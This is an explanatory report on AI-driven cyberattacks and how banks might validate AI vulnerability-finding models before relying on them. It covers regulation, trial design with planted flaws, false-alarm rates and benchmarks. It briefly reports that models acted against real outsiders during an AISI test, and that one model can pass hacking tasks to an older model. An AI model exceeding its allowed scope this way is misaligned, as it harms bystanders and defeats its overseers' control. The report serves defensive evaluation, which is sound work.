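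Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers combined the frameworks with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC found that the frameworks worked faster than human attackers, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. It also stressed that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. But the frameworks could find in minutes a forgotten key or an unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency saw.

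The best-known framework was Artex, which attackers reportedly used against the European Commission in October. The FBI warned that criminals and state-backed groups were using it. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the autumn attacks took services offline and others gave the attackers a foothold for later use.

This is good evidence that AI is making attacks cheaper and faster. It adds little support for the more dramatic claims that AI can find unknown flaws (zero-days), because these attackers didn't need any. Many of the attacks would have come through an old password or a server that should have been switched off, so preparing only for zero-days would not have protected a bank from them.

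The NCSC's finding is still directional, because the agency reported "a marked rise" without giving a number or saying how many of the victims were banks. The rise could be smaller than it looks if organisations have become more alert to AI and report it more often. It could also be larger, because the frameworks make a lot of noise on a network and are easy to detect, so the agency is more likely to know about them than about a quiet attack. The agency warned that future frameworks might be stealthier.

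Three weeks earlier, however, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were fixing far more flaws than before, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October.

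The two reports may not conflict, because attackers could be using AI to exploit old weaknesses while doing little so far with the newly discovered flaws. That would give banks time to install the patches. It may not last, because Anthropic's own study found that its models can turn a recent patch into a working exploit.

David Chismon, who co-wrote the NCSC's post, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences aren't mature enough to rely on. The British joint statement had suggested in May that firms consider AI-enabled defences that could match the speed of the attacks. A bank can follow that advice by trying such tools, but if Chismon is right, it shouldn't depend on them yet.

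### Does acting early waste money or spread alarm?

*The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) quotes several security specialists who think the warnings do harm. One of them, Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, takes the risks seriously but complains that people use cybersecurity as an excuse for "AI doomer arguments" when businesses should be strengthening their systems.

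Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, capable of taking over the entire internet. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei didn't explain how the botnet would break into computers, survive or escape the police. The criticism is fair, because a bank can't test a forecast or make specific preparations for it without an explanation of how the attack would work.

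But a bank has reason to patch faster even if it doesn't believe Amodei. The specialists Johnson quotes think established security controls can deal with most of the danger, and supervisors recommend largely the same controls. Sceptical and worried banks should therefore start with much the same measures.

The $2 million for faster patching is worth spending, for the same reason that people insure houses that probably won't burn down. The complaint about wasted money is partly right, because at 39% belief the claim is more likely false than true, and the spending will probably turn out to have been unnecessary.

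Some of the spending would be useful even if attackers never improved. In May, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told organisations to expect a surge of urgent updates as AI uncovers old flaws, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. That surge has since arrived, and banks have to install the updates regardless of who found the flaws. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) argues that years of "tech on the cheap" left British organisations exposed, which would make much of this spending overdue maintenance. The NCSC's job is to promote security, and it doesn't pay for the banks' security work, so it may underestimate the cost.

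The objection has more force when the spending is large or when a supplier is selling the remedy. Synack, for example, now offers a "Glasswing-Readiness Assessment", named after Anthropic's programme. The service may be good, but a bank should ask what it would find that the bank's existing tests don't. In Kutler and Weldon's article, the lawyer and author Thomas Vartanian says that even if Mythos Preview falls short of the hype, banks may have to consider whether the law's standard of care requires them to use it or something similar. A bank could then buy a tool mainly to protect itself in court.

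Alarm causes problems of its own. Staff who hear a new warning every month stop listening, and customers who think their bank is unsafe may move their money. A bank can reduce both risks by claiming no more than its evidence supports. Its board can approve faster patching on the grounds that attacks are getting cheaper and that nobody knows how much the bank's own risk has grown.

It also helps to begin with steps the bank can undo. A bank that speeds up its patching this year can slow down again next year if the threat turns out to be smaller than it feared. But if it dismisses its human testers and the model performs worse than expected, it may struggle to hire them back.

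## What should a bank test for itself before relying on a model?

Before a bank lets a model replace a scanner or a human tester, it needs to measure how many flaws the model misses in the bank's own code, because no published test shows this. Banks already routinely validate models from outside suppliers before relying on them, including the credit-scoring and fraud-detection models they have bought for decades.

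### How banks check models they did not build

Three American bank regulators updated their description of model review in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly on 17 April. Reviewers first check whether the model's design suits the job, which is hard with a bought model because the supplier may keep its code and data secret. Where the theory behind a model is hard to examine, the guidance accepts other evidence, such as a comparison with other models. That evidence is the practical choice for a large language model, because even its developer can't fully explain how it reaches an answer.

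The bank compares the model's output with what happened. A credit model predicts which borrowers will default, and within a few years the bank knows how accurate the predictions were. The bank gets much less feedback on a model that searches code for flaws. If the model reports no flaws in a payment program and nobody attacks the program, the bank never learns whether the model missed something. The bank can check for missed flaws by planting some in a copy of its code and counting how many the model finds.

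These checks continue after the bank starts using the model, because the model or the bank's business may change. The regulators also recommend "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to force changes. The team that chose the model can't provide this.

A bank with an urgent need can start using a model before validation is complete, as long as it limits the use or watches the model more closely. This approach would have suited the banks that got Mythos Preview in April, because they could fix any flaws it found and keep all their existing tests running.

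### Which rules apply

The April guidance doesn't formally cover Mythos Preview, because a footnote excludes generative AI (models that produce text or code) and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. The guidance isn't binding even for the models it does cover, though regulators can still act against unsafe practices. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that general risk-management expectations still apply to the excluded tools. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that examiners already ask about AI governance, suppliers and kill switches in routine examinations.

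The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners. OCC (2026), which uses the administration's new term for AI, "super intelligence", advises stricter controls where a failure would do more harm, however simple or advanced the technology. A basic program that can start payments may therefore need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework creates no new expectations for banks but shows what examiners may look at, including testing and suppliers.

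In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its expectations in *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023). The principles apply only to firms with permission to use internal models to calculate the capital they must hold. They don't single out any technology, but regulators deliberately included factors relevant to AI, according to Financial Institutions News. The consultancy Jaywing, which has a commercial interest in a broad reading, thinks the principles cover generative AI too. That seems right, since the PRA met 21 firms in October 2025 to discuss applying them to AI (slides in PRA, 2025). So a model that finds flaws probably falls under the British principles at a large bank in London, but not under the April guidance at a similar bank in New York.

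The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, keeps a bank fully responsible for work it hands to a technology supplier. The bank must keep a register of its supplier contracts and have a plan for leaving each supplier that supports a critical function. Contracts for those functions must let the bank and its supervisors inspect and audit the supplier. But DORA doesn't set a standard for how accurate a model's findings must be, so a bank could meet every contract rule and still rely on a model that misses half the flaws in the bank's systems.

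DORA also requires the more important institutions to carry out a threat-led penetration test, normally at least every three years. Skilled testers imitate real attackers on the bank's live systems, and nobody warns the bank's security team. The test therefore includes the defending team that AISI's simulated networks lacked. The testers could use an AI model as one of their tools, but they would need very tight controls, because models acted against real outsiders in AISI's July incident and a bank's live systems hold its customers' money.

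### A trial on the bank's own code

A useful trial needs about 60 flaws that the model can't have seen. Some can be past flaws that the bank fixed privately and puts back into an isolated copy of its code. The bank's engineers can write the rest. To avoid contamination, the bank should use no flaws from public databases and should leave the code's change history out of the copy.

Past flaws can make the comparison unfair, because if the bank's scanner found most of them the first time, it will find them again and look better than it is. The bank should also include flaws found in other ways, such as by outside testers or through real incidents. New flaws that engineers write for the trial may be easier to spot than natural ones, because engineers tend to write obvious mistakes. Before the trial, someone has to prove that an attacker could exploit each flaw, past or new.

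The test cases should resemble the bank's own systems, including old payment code and configuration flaws. They should also vary, because the bank would learn little more from sixty versions of the same flaw than from one.

The bank also has to protect its code. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI*, official advice on using AI to find flaws, warns that a tool may send source code to its vendor. The contract should stop the vendor from keeping the code or training on it. If the hidden flaws end up in the next model's training data, the bank can't reuse them to test that model.

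The current scanner and the usual human testers then search the same copy, each with the same total budget as the model. The budget must include staff time spent checking reports, which can easily cost more than the tokens. A cheap model can search the code several times within that budget. The bank may combine the results if it would do so in daily use, but it must then count the false alarms from every run.

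Graders shouldn't know whether a report came from the model, the scanner or a person. A model's prose is often easy to recognise, so the bank can have all the reports rewritten in one plain format. A report that matches none of the flaws hidden for the test may still be correct, since the copy also contains real flaws that nobody has found yet. Two graders should check each of these reports separately, with a third to settle disagreements.

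The results might look like this (the numbers are invented, and the intervals are Wilson intervals):

| Method | Flaws found, of 60 | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current scanner | 30 | 50% | 38% to 62% |
| Human testers | 39 | 65% | 52% to 76% |
| Model | 45 | 75% | 63% to 84% |
| Scanner and model together | 50 | 83% | 72% to 91% |
| Testers and model together | 54 | 90% | 80% to 95% |

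The model found 20 flaws that the scanner missed, while the scanner found five that the model missed. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 0.4% of the time, which is strong evidence that the model is better. The scanner is still worth keeping because it costs little to run and found flaws that the model missed.

The comparison with the human testers is less clear. The model found 15 flaws that they missed, and they found nine that it missed. If they were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 31% of the time. The trial gives a strong case for adding the model but a weak one for replacing the testers. A manager who looked only at the totals might replace them anyway, and in this trial the bank would then have missed the nine flaws that only they found.

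The bank should set its pass mark before the trial. If it wants good evidence that the model catches at least 70% of flaws, finding 45 of 60 isn't enough, because the 95% confidence interval extends down to 63%. The model would need to find 49, which puts the lower bound just above 70%.

With that pass mark, the bank can test parts of the code in random order and stop at the twelfth miss, when the model can no longer reach 49. The bank shouldn't stop early just because the running score looks good, since a model with a true catch rate of 60% will sometimes find nine of the first ten flaws.

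A pass mark of 49 is strict. A model that truly catches 70% of such flaws would pass only about 3% of the time, and one that catches 85% would fail about 18% of the time. A bank that finds this too strict can test with more flaws or accept a lower standard, but it should decide before it sees the results.

### Why false alarms matter

A bank's test should measure false alarms as well as the catch rate. In most code, nearly every function (a small, self-contained piece of a program) is sound, so even a low false alarm rate can produce many more false reports than real ones.

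Take a program with 10,000 functions, of which 100 have a flaw. A tool that catches 80% of the flaws finds 80. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 sound functions, it raises 495 false alarms. Engineers then have 575 alerts to check, and only 14% are real. In general, if s is the share of flaws the tool catches, f the share of sound functions it wrongly flags and d the share of functions with a flaw, the share of alerts that are real is:

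sd / (sd + f(1 − d))

The false-alarm rate f has a very large effect when flaws are rare. The table uses a fixed catch rate of 80% and an assumed half hour of an engineer's time for each alert.

| Sound functions wrongly flagged | Alerts | Share that are real | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 575 | 14% | 288 |
| 1% | 179 | 45% | 90 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 89% | 45 |

Engineers who have dismissed six false alerts in a row may dismiss the seventh without reading it properly, even if it is real. This may be a worse effect than the wasted hours.

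A small trial can't measure such low rates. If the model raised no false alarms on 60 sound functions, its true rate could still be as high as 6%. So the bank should also run the model on a few thousand functions from ordinary code and have graders check every alert. Thirty false alarms in 3,000 sound functions would give a rate of 1%, with an interval of about 0.7% to 1.4%.

Amazon's cloud business has published the largest test of this problem. AWS's *The state of AI for security* introduces the Deception Benchmark, which has 14,822 code samples, of which Amazon scores 9,695. About half contain a real flaw. The others look dangerous but are safe, for example because a network rule elsewhere blocks the attack. Amazon tested 12 models in two ways, first asking directly whether the code was vulnerable and then using prompts that called for proof of an exploit. Four of the results show the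 pattern:

| Model | Direct question: false alarms | Direct question: misses | Proof prompt: false alarms | Proof prompt: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 1.5% | 10.1% | 33.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 0.9% | 58.6% | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.5% | 5.2% | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 89.2% | 1.2% | 45.2% | 15.5% |

When prompted directly, most of the models flagged nearly everything as vulnerable. The proof prompt reduced false alarms but increased misses. No model kept both rates below 10%, which Amazon considers the minimum standard for daily use.

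Amazon's minimum is too lenient for searching ordinary code. In the program with 10,000 functions, a tool with a false-alarm rate of exactly 10% and a miss rate of exactly 10% would raise 1,080 alerts, of which 90, or one in twelve, would be real.

Models would probably do better in a real search than they did on this test. Amazon removed samples that leading models got right easily, so the safe code in the test is much more misleading than most safe code. The models also had only one attempt, with no tools and no way to try an attack. Amazon sells security tools, so it gains if customers decide that a model alone isn't enough. Its own model, Nova, did no better than most, so there is no sign that Amazon designed the test to favor it.

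### What field trials have found

The UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which the NCSC runs jointly with the technology ministry, has tried frontier models on government software. Its June 2026 paper, *When AI Leaves the Lab*, describes a month of weekly sessions in which nine public organisations used the models to search their published code. They made 407 findings, including critical flaws that could let an attacker bypass a login or run code. They fixed all the critical flaws and saw no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

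One flaw was in an automated workflow behind an important digital service. The workflow copied text from a public comment into a command, so a stranger could run code on the government's machine by posting a specially written comment. They might then have stolen the keys stored on the machine and altered the project.

The teams built their own harnesses. One sent each project through six AI stages, each challenging the previous stage's results, and a person then checked every line of what remained. Another ran ordinary scanners first and gave the results to the models as leads. The centre concluded that harness design matters more than model choice, which supports what Aisle's founder argued in April. Similarly, when AISI searched its own cloud systems, methods that took more human effort gave more conclusive results.

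The models' tokens cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding. That excludes staff time, which could cost far more. If checking one finding took two hours at £60 an hour, checking all 407 would cost nearly £49,000.

A bank can conclude from the trial that such a search is affordable and finds real problems. It can't work out what share of the flaws the search caught, because nobody knows how many the code contained. The centre also gave no false-alarm rate. It had no comparison group, so ordinary scanners alone might have found many of the 407. Some of the 407 were already known and under control. Public code also differs from a bank's, since it has already passed extensive checks and a model may have seen it in training. The centre's job includes promoting AI for cyber defence, which gives it a reason to present the trial as a success, though it was open about the burden of checking findings.

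In December, the government reported more than 1,300 flaws across 18 departments, according to iTnews' *UK says AI trial found more than 1300 security flaws* (2026). These results may come from the centre's planned second phase, which was to include private code. A larger count from more departments doesn't show that the models improved.

Several large American banks have had Mythos Preview since April, but none appears to have reported what share of the flaws in its code the model missed, or what share of the model's findings were false alarms. Banks have good reasons to keep the flaws themselves secret, but they could publish these two rates without helping an attacker.

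**How much do models' findings overlap?** A November study by the company Echo suggests that a single model finds only some of the issues in a codebase. Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 on three widely used open-source projects, with the same harness. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the models produced 446 findings, which Echo reduced to 121 distinct potential issues. Only one of these issues appeared in all three models' results, while 20 appeared in two models' results and 100 in just one model's.

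Ecologists have a formula for estimating how many species a survey missed, and it works for flaws too. If many species turn up in only one sample, there are probably many more that turned up in none. With m samples, f₁ species that appear in only one and f₂ that appear in exactly two, the number missed is at least roughly:

((m − 1) / m) × f₁² / 2f₂

For Echo's results, that is 2/3 × 100² / 40, or about 167 missed issues on top of the 121 found. The average model found about 48 issues, which would be roughly one in six of the estimated total.

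That estimate depends heavily on how many of the 121 issues are real. A false report is likely to come from only one model, so false reports inflate the estimate. If half of the 100 single-model issues were false, the estimate would fall to about 42 missed flaws, in addition to the 71 real ones found. Some of the disagreement between models may also be chance, because one model run twice can find different flaws. Echo has a commercial interest in showing that finding flaws is harder than it looks.

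A bank can use the same formula on its own code and compare the result with a second estimate of what the model misses, based on the flaws planted in that code. If the two estimates differ widely, the planted flaws probably don't resemble the real ones.

### When the supplier changes the model

A validation covers one version of the model in one set-up. The OCC's framework suggests that a bank reassess each use after a material change, and Morrison Foerster notes that the framework allows for models that suppliers update continuously. A change to the harness, the instructions or the supplier's safety filters can matter as much as a new model version.

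A bank can't assume that a newer model is better for its purpose. In Amazon's results with the proof prompt, GPT-5.4 raised false alarms on 10.1% of the safe samples, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol did so on 58.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol missed fewer flaws, so the update might suit a bank with plenty of staff to check alerts, but the false alarms might overwhelm a smaller team.

The contract should let the bank stay on a fixed version and require the vendor to give notice of changes and keep the old version available long enough for the bank to compare it with the new one. The bank should also record which model answered each request. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, can pass hacking tasks to an older model, so a bank could validate one model and get its answers from another.

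A quick repeat of the trial can catch a large drop in performance but not a small one. Suppose the old version found 45 of 60 flaws and the new version finds 40 of the same 60, missing eight that the old one found and finding three that it missed. Two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about 23% of the time, so the bank can't be sure that the new one is worse. It could keep the old version while it runs a larger test. It should also hold some flaws back from the first trial, in case the supplier's new model has learned the others.

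Between updates, the bank can hide a few new flaws each month and record how many the model finds. For every flaw that testers or attackers find later, it should also check whether the model had searched that code and missed the flaw. A few such cases can show which kinds of flaw the model tends to miss, but they won't give a reliable miss rate.

### Banks without the staff or the access

Most banks can't run a trial like this alone. The April guidance is aimed mainly at American banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and smaller ones rarely have engineers who could write 60 realistic flaws. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. In September, the agencies' umbrella group published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use when inspecting AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). The questions may help a small bank decide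 what to ask a supplier, but they don't provide test results.

Small banks can share a trial. If twenty banks each contributed three flaws and split the cost, a $200,000 trial would cost each of them $10,000. The joint result would describe the group's software better than it would describe any one bank's. Even if the model found all three of a bank's flaws, its true catch rate on that bank's code could be as low as 44%. A shared trial therefore works best when the members run the same software.

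Many small banks use the same main banking system because they buy it from one of a few suppliers. The supplier has the source code and can fix what it finds, so it makes sense for the supplier to pay for a trial of the model on that system. Its customers should insist that someone independent choose the flaws and grade the reports, since the supplier would like a good result. DORA already allows something similar by letting several institutions that share a supplier take part in one pooled penetration test.

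Governments can also do some of the work. In June, President Trump ordered an American clearinghouse for software flaws, now named Gold Eagle. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts consider the government's promises for it overblown but think it could help organisations decide what to patch first. That would help even a bank that has no model.

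A small bank buying an AI security tool can ask the seller for its catch rate, its false-alarm rate and the exact version tested. The seller can also submit the tool's answers to Amazon, which keeps its benchmark's correct answers secret and scores entries itself. If the seller can't say how often the tool is wrong, the bank should expect its own staff to find out by checking the tool's alerts. A bank with nobody to check 575 alerts would do better to spend the money on installing patches faster.
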